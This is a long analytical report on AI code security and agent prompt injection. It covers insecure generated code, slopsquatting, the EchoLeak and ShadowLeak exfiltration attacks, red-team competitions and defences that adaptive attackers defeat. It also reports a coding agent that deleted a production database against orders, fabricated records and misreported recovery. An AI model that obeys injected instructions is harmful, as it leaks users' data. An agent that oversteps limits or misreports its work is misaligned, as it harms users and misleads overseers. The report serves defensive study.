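A request for code usually describes what the program should do and leaves out who might misuse it. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that records incoming messages in a log. The simplest version writes each message unchanged. If strangers can send messages, one of them can include a line break followed by a false entry, and the log will show an event that never happened. Preventing this takes one extra step, but nothing in the request shows that it is needed. A colleague on the project might know that the messages come from the public and add the step.

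In tests of this weakness, almost every model produced working code that was nearly always insecure. A similar flaw in web response headers was almost as common. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that the models can avoid such flaws, because GPT-5 handled the header correctly in more than half of its working programs.

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) tested eight models and found that more than 56% of each model's code was vulnerable. The rate was 66% when the requirements were ambiguous and 52% when security conflicted with functionality. The second rate may be lower because a request with an explicit conflict at least mentions security.

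Newer models can also add flaws by writing more general code. For one search task, older models used a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different pieces of text. Some patterns take extremely long to match, so a user who supplies both the pattern and the text can overload the machine.

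### How often does working code fail a security test?

Recent studies report high but very different rates of vulnerable code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average, with a range of 48.4% to 62.4%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) examined 81 pieces of code from each of seven tools and found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of them. These rates are higher than Copilot's in 2021, but they don't show that models have become worse, because the studies used different prompts and *Security of LLM-generated Code* counted any vulnerability, whereas Pearce and colleagues looked for one per program. Researchers also tend to choose tasks where security matters, so the rates do not describe everyday code.

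Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving successive models the same tasks. Their study, a preprint from October 2026, covers three releases from each of seven model families. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages, which made 380,800 programs in all. One test checked whether a program did its job, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. The prompts did not ask for secure code. The main measure was:

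gap = share of programs that work − share that both work and pass the security test

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap has more than halved since GPT-4o, when it was about 30%. Google's gap barely changed, but its models did improve, because many more of the programs they write now work. The table shows these changes, with some figures calculated from the published results.

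| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 69% | 94% |
| Programs that work and pass the security test | about 38% | 66% |
| Gap | about 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working programs | about 45% | about 30% |

Someone who uses only code that works would therefore encounter fewer insecure programs than before, although nearly a third would still fail.

Switching to a newer or cheaper model can make generated code less secure. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 worst categories of weakness. The researchers also compared smaller models with the flagships released alongside them. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the smaller model was less secure in eight of the nine that were.

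The benchmark is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have entered their training data and made the newer models look better. Several categories have only one or two tasks, and every task asks for a single function. Larger programs may be no safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite BaxBench, a benchmark that asks models to write complete server applications. Attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications.

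### Packages that do not exist

Most programs depend on packages, reusable code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Sometimes a model suggests installing a package that does not exist. This is normally harmless because the installation fails. But an attacker can prompt the same model, collect the names it invents and publish malicious packages under them. A programmer who then installs one of these packages because the model suggested it will run the attacker's code.

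This attack is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register names that resemble those of popular packages and wait for someone to mistype. In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from the model and may look nothing like the name of a real package.

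Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; published at USENIX Security in 2025). They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and compared the recommended packages with lists from both registries. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

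An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared every time, and in 39% it never reappeared. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, so simple misspellings explain few of them. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for the wrong language.

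*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reused Spracklen and colleagues' prompts with five newer models and obtained 199,840 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from the responses. The old prompts may also have entered the newer models' training data.

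Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt reduced the share to 11.5%.

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had been registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. Some of those may also have been malicious, but researchers and defenders reserve names too. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests. These results are evidence that attackers could use this method, but not that they are using it in a large campaign.

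Checking that a package exists protects a programmer only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the malicious package passes the check.

### Do people write safer code?

The flaw rate of generated code means little unless it is compared with that of human-written code. In the peer-reviewed study *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took functions from open-source projects and had three models write new versions from the descriptions in the original code. They searched more than 500,000 samples with static analysis, which looks for known insecure patterns without running the code. On average, a model produced about 5,000 more vulnerable samples than people did in Python and 18,000 more in Java.

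*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to 787,562 pairs of functions and added C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. The models again did worse than people in Python and Java, but in C people wrote more code with serious memory errors than the models did. Santos de Moura and colleagues found C to be the least secure language for most models, but because of other weaknesses, such as failing to restrict which files a user can reach. They counted tasks about memory safety separately, and every model had its lowest rate of insecure code on those.

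Neither comparison with people is entirely fair. The models received only a short description, while the human programmers knew the rest of the project and may have had years to correct their code. Static analysis also misses many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on Copilot's code in which an automatic tool found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. If static analysis detects human mistakes more easily than a model's, or the reverse, the comparison will be biased.

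The models in these comparisons were also older than today's best. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and still found security problems in about a third of its answers, but they had chosen those tasks because earlier code for them had so many problems.

Models can also help remove flaws. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) used Copilot's chat assistant to repair some of Copilot's insecure code. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real packages from their own invented ones more than 75% of the time. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), tools that use language models now find unknown vulnerabilities even in code that experts and automated tests have examined heavily, and should be able to do the same in generated code. (Attackers can use the same ability.) A company that has a model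 check and repair its code may therefore release code with fewer flaws than the studies of first drafts suggest, but those studies do not measure this.

### Fewer flaws per line, more flaws in total

Models now write much of the code at some companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported by a company that sells the model, and it does not show how closely people checked the code.

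If models let a company write more code, the number of flaws can rise even when the code becomes safer:

total flaws = flaws per line × lines written

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Before | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written per month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 5 | 3 |
| Total flaws | 50 | 90 |
| Flaws left if reviewers catch 60% | 20 | 36 |

The flaw rate falls by 40%, but there is three times as much code, so the total number of flaws rises by 80%. Reviewers would have to read all of that code and catch 78% of the flaws to leave only 20, as before.

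Rates per line can also mislead in the other direction. Improta and colleagues found that models wrote functions roughly half as long as people's. If a person's 20-line function and a model's 10-line function each contain one flaw, the model's rate per line is twice as high.

The limited evidence on how well people review generated code is not encouraging. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in its security, and another in which novices overestimated the reliability of AI output and spent less time verifying it. Spracklen and colleagues cited the finding about confidence in 2024, so it comes from older assistants. Improta and colleagues cite a study of real projects in which a substantial share of the problems introduced by AI-written code were never fixed. They add that reviewers learned their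 habits on human-written code and may not look for mistakes such as a package that does not exist.

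## What changes when the model can act on other systems?

A programmer can read generated code before running it, but an agent often acts before anyone has read its output, because people use agents to avoid doing each step themselves. A model's mistake, or an attacker's planted instruction, can therefore take effect immediately in any system the agent can access.

### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so developers build an agent by writing software that acts on the text. The software lists the available tools in the prompt, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that sends email. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, naming a tool and its inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then processes the longer prompt and may request another tool, and this repeats until it writes a final answer.

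Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. Because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, it may follow the instruction and output a request to send the invoice. The agent's software then logs in to the mail server with the user's credentials, and the server sends the message after confirming that the user may send email. Every permission check gives the correct result, even though the user never wanted to send anything.

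The agent is then a confused deputy in David C's sense, because it uses the user's authority to send the attacker an invoice the attacker has no right to read. Ordinary permission checks cannot prevent this, because they test which account made a request, not who prompted it.

An attacker who fools a classifier gets a wrong label. This can do damage, such as when a spam filter deletes a real invoice, but the developer decided in advance what the software does with each label. With an agent, the attacker can choose the action and its details, such as the recipient of an email, the file to delete or the amount to pay. The possible harm depends mainly on the agent's tools and permissions.

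### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the research team's account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses why Microsoft's defences failed.

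The attack began when the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email as relevant material. The researchers had written the email to cover many common office subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. The attacker did not need an account with the victim's organisation, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

Copilot followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from its prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the victim's browser sent the address, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. The victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

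The attack crossed six boundaries.

| Boundary | Purpose | How the attack crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Copilot | Let only employees ask questions | Outsiders can send email, which Copilot retrieves |
| Injection filter | Detect text that tries to instruct the model | The email read like instructions to its human recipient |
| Separation of outside and internal material | Keep an outsider's text away from internal data | The model processed both in one prompt |
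| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from answers | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses |
| References to sources | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

Ravia considers the mixing of outside and internal material the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation". The theft depended on the model's mistake, but also on more conventional failures in the link filter and the approved list, both of which a web security specialist would have recognised.

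Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs the service, so it was well placed to look for such evidence, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

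### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Five days after the advisory, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three properties that together allow an attacker to steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

Copilot had all three. It could read the victim's mailbox and files, it retrieved email from strangers, and its answers could make a browser contact an outside server. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. Without outside email, the attacker could not have given Copilot instructions, and without the image request, the stolen data would have stayed in the victim's chat window.

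The routes by which stolen data leaves a system can be hard to recognise. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the victim's browser and company monitoring software might therefore have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

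Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. This claim is too strong, because Willison lists 14 earlier attacks of this type that researchers had found, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no specific action by the user is narrower and more plausible.

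Willison reports that companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, which left the model as easy to fool as before. This kind of repair works only if one company controls the whole product, and many users now assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each be fairly safe alone but dangerous together. One MCP server for GitHub had all three properties by itself, because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

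Willison's properties cover data theft but not some other kinds of harm. If an agent reads untrusted content and can make changes, such as deleting files or approving payments, an attacker may be able to sabotage the user's work even if the agent has no way to send data out.

### Two public competitions

Researchers have tested how often such attacks succeed by offering prizes for them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents based on 22 models. The competition had 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke one of the rules it had been given. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

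Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Success rates were higher when calculated as a share of user sessions.

| Goal of the attack | Direct: the user is the attacker | Indirect: the attack arrives in outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
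| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often overall, and the gap was widest for actions. But participants chose their own targets and methods, so part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios or the people who attempted them.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models. An attacker who collects attacks that worked elsewhere is much more dangerous than the average competitor.

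*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a stricter test. It covered only indirect attacks, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the assistant does this and gives the user a normal-looking summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and the final response was usually judged by a language model, which has the weaknesses of any such judge.

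In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the rate was 4.8% for those that call tools, 3.1% for those that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

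These rates aren't comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, which was measured per session and did not require concealment. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates do not measure how often attacks happen or succeed outside the competition. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn.

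That description is more accurate for the conditions than for the percentages. The average includes beginners' attempts and early drafts of attacks that later worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A patient attacker could test many versions privately on a public model and plant only one that works.

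In both competitions, models' capability had little connection to their resistance to attack. In the later one, the correlation between models' scores on a science test and the success rate of attacks was −0.31, which was not statistically significant with so few models. The AI Security Institute found a similarly weak relationship for jailbreaks.

### Success after repeated attempts

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts would be:

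1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so attempts are not independent, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost everything. A developer who publishes only the single-attempt rate therefore leaves out information that customers need and cannot calculate for themselves.

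The table collects results for several models. Only the rows for the newer Gray Swan benchmark are comparable with one another.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
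| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% after 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that the attacks never succeeded against the model in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model was operating a computer, the attacks' success rate was 57.1% after 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. A customer who had read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

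Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains that Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark built from the 2025 competition because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked on many models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results in the table, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

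Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The comparison therefore doesn't obviously disadvantage the competitors. However, a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and developers can train on similar ones. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models for use in such training. An attacker who designs new attacks for Opus 5 may succeed more than 2% of the time.

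Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who adapt. In an earlier browser test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 8.0% of its attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in 20.

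Other developers publish fewer injection results than Anthropic. When VentureBeat compared safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

### Advisories and malicious software

Competitions measure what invited attackers can do. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* collects vulnerabilities, company advisories and breach reports from deployed systems. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises the June 2026 edition and notes that the previous year's edition mostly listed plausible threats.

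OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, of which 28 are coding agents. The five with the most security advisories are:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

An advisory records that someone found a flaw and the project disclosed it. A popular project with a careful security team may publish more advisories than a neglected one with worse code. Advisory counts also combine flaws in the model's behaviour with ordinary software bugs, so they are poor evidence of how often attackers succeed or which product is safest.

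Cursor, a programming tool, let its agent run approved commands without asking the user. An attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that one of these normally harmless commands ran malicious code, without the user getting a chance to object. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could change the limits of the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent.

Criminals have also attacked the tools that agents use. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions and then added one line of code that stole data. Users had installed the attacker's software and given it access, so the attacker did not have to hide an instruction in a document.

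### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that programs use to send requests to many language models, and several popular agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appeared to contain software that searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to an outside server. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran automatically when preparing releases.

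In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three causes of the attack on it. All steps of LiteLLM's release process shared one computing environment, the passwords for publishing packages were stored there permanently, and the process downloaded Trivy without specifying a trusted version. A compromised copy of Trivy could therefore read the passwords, which the attackers used to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

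Accounts of the attack differ on who or what carried it out. Help Net Security, summarising OWASP, attributes it to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which supposedly needed no human direction after launch. It adds that anyone who installed the update also received the bot. The maintainers describe a program that steals credentials and don't mention a bot. Integrity360, a security company, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

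Sources also disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. Help Net Security reports three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads, while the maintainers say that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. Integrity360 says they were discovered 69 minutes after the first malicious version appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' figure.

The claim that users downloaded an autonomous bot is probably wrong, because the maintainers had the best access to the packages and do not mention one. A bot may still have helped at an earlier stage, since Help Net Security also reports that hackerbot-claw had exploited badly configured projects on GitHub in February. The maintainers' accounts do not rule this out, because they published them within days, while the investigation was still open.

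In these accounts, attackers stole a password and published malicious code, as they had done with ordinary packages for years. They did not need to fool a language model. The attacks are relevant to agents because the victims had installed agent-related software, and machines with such software often hold valuable credentials.

### Are most known cases still demonstrations?

Researchers found the prompt injection flaws EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, companies fixed them, and nobody has identified a victim. Most of the cases on Willison's list followed the same course. The clearest criminal attacks here, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM, relied on malicious code instead. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer simple methods that already work.

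The figures in Help Net Security's article do not establish its headline claim that prompt injection drives most security failures of agents in production. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risk categories on its list for agents, but this does not show how many incidents involve prompt injection, because a category may contain many incidents or hardly any.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, though. A successful attack may still give the user a normal-looking answer, as in the second competition, and stolen data may leave from the provider's servers, where the victim's company cannot see it. Prompt injection also lacks the obstacles that may have kept criminals from using adversarial examples. An attacker can write an injection in ordinary English and place it where thousands of agents will read it. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence of practical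 danger than the previous decade's image attacks were.

Agents have also caused serious damage without an attacker. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database after its user told it to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. OWASP points out that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the deletion.

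## Which security controls still work, and which fail?

Zhu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many existing security controls, which limit what an attacker or a faulty program can do, would transfer badly to generative AI. Conventional controls are designed for systems made of separate parts with predictable effects, where engineers can replace one part and know what will happen to the rest. Zhu and colleagues expected attacks on language models to resemble the manipulation of a company's staff more than technical exploits. The table gives the assumption behind six of the controls they judged inadequate.

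| Control | What it assumes about software | Does a language model meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | Unwanted input has a form that a rule can describe | No, the same meaning can take almost any form |
| Signature blocking | An attack keeps its recognisable features when someone reuses it | No, anyone can paraphrase or translate it |
| Patching | Programmers can find a flaw and repair it without changing anything else | No, but the software around the model does |
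| Reliance on vendors | The vendor knows what each customer needs to prevent | Only for needs that most customers share |
| Access control | An administrator can list in advance what each user or program needs | Only if the task is narrow |
| Sandboxing | A program can do its work with little outside contact | Rarely, if the model is an agent |

### Filters and signatures

A rule-based filter blocks text that meets a predefined condition, such as containing a certain phrase. Antivirus software compares files with the signatures, or known features, of earlier malicious files. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that many jailbreaks still work after translation or with garbled spelling, so no list of phrases or signatures can cover them. They concluded that a useful filter would need some intelligence of its own.

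Developers have since trained classifiers to detect injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested several on an agent built from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Injections that openly told the agent to disregard its instructions succeeded 25% of the time without a defence, and a classifier called PromptGuard stopped all of them. Injections that imitated the descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded 42% of the time without a defence and 31% with PromptGuard.

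Filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. When PromptGuard flags an email or web page, it discards the whole text, including the parts the user needs. Across five kinds of injection, the agent completed the user's task in 26% of attacked cases with PromptGuard, compared with 44% without a defence. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work could exploit this by adding suspicious text to documents its agents have to read.

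### Why stopping 99% of attacks is not enough

If a filter stops 99% of prompt injections and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

The table applies the same calculation to other filters and numbers of attempts.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
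| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a filter fails one-tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real obstacle if each attempt takes a person an hour, but not if software sends the messages.

Real attempts are rarely independent, as the tests on Claude Opus 4.5 showed. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message 100 times works no better than sending it once. But an attacker who can see which attempts came closest, and rewrites those, should do better than 63%.

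In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes of filters that catch 99% of prompt injections that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He argues that if defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into systems within moments. That failure rate is acceptable for a spam filter, because one unwanted advertisement in a hundred does little harm, but one successful injection may be enough to steal a mailbox.

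### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Published defences often scored above 99% in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Their developers had typically tested them on a fixed set of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that wasn't adapted to the defence.

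Nasr and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power. They ran automated searches that revised each attack based on how well the previous one worked, and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Every type of defence in the study failed. Two methods that add reminders or markers to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the old attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the new ones. For Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

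These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests followed each defence's original set-up. They also don't measure how much effort a criminal would need, because the tests were meant to find out whether each defence could fail and deliberately did not limit the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and some real injections are probably unsophisticated. According to SC Media, an April 2026 Google study found injections on public web pages that ranged from harmless pranks to attempts to steal data.

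### Can a developer patch a model?

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and checking that everything else still works. A language model has no lines of code that correspond to a particular flaw, so the nearest equivalent to a patch is further training. Zhu and colleagues explain that different kinds of knowledge and ability may be entangled in the same parameters, which makes it hard to change one behaviour without affecting others.

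One approach trains the model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a web page or email. But the model can only apply the ranking if it correctly identifies the source, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on a text's style than on the markers labeling its source. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to rank instructions this way. He and colleagues attacked it with software that kept rewriting its injections, for up to 248 attempts per task, and hijacked the agent in 37 of 40 tasks. They had no version of the model without this training for comparison, so the test does not show that the training was useless, only that an attacker can overcome a ranking learned in training.

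Another approach is to collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them. A study by He and colleagues found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every successful injection. They then retrained the models on each collection, either by having them imitate correct behaviour or by rewarding them for completing the user's task and ignoring the injection. They tested each retrained model on 40 different tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the result of whichever attack worked best.

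| Model | Method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, with 7,132 injections to 4,282 for Qwen. Yet models trained on PISmith's collection were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. He et al. suggest that an attack tool tends to find one trick that works and reword it thousands of times, so a model trained on its attacks learns to resist only a few tricks.

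The evidence for the finding is weak. Two of the three differences amount to one or two tasks, and only the result for Qwen with rewards is large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The experiment compared two collections of attacks, so it did not show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

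It also did not show that extra examples are harmful in themselves. He and colleagues built a third attack tool that is rewarded for finding new kinds of trick. Its collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections against Qwen, and that collection produced the most resistant model in all four comparisons. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, although these results come from the team that designed the tool.

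The retraining also damaged other abilities, as Zhu and colleagues had predicted. Before retraining, Qwen completed 62% of ordinary tasks that contained no attack, and Llama completed 40%. All eight versions retrained on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections did worse, and the worst Llama version completed only 15%. A more elaborate method, which gives feedback on individual tokens, avoided this loss, with Qwen completing 65% and Llama 41%. Entangled parameters therefore make a model difficult to patch, but the damage to other abilities can be avoided.

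With the new attack collection and this training method combined, the rewriting attacks hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in at most 4 of 40 tasks. He and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, and a stronger attacker might do much better. In the same series of tests, a Llama model trained with Meta SecAlign failed in at most 5 of 40 tasks, yet Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap.

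Patching still works for the software around a model, as it did for EchoLeak. Users of a hosted model get a retrained version as soon as the company releases it, but people who run open models may keep an old version for years.

### What a vendor cannot know

Zhu and colleagues argue against customers leaving all of this to the model vendor, because vendors train models to follow values that most people share, while each application has its own security requirements.

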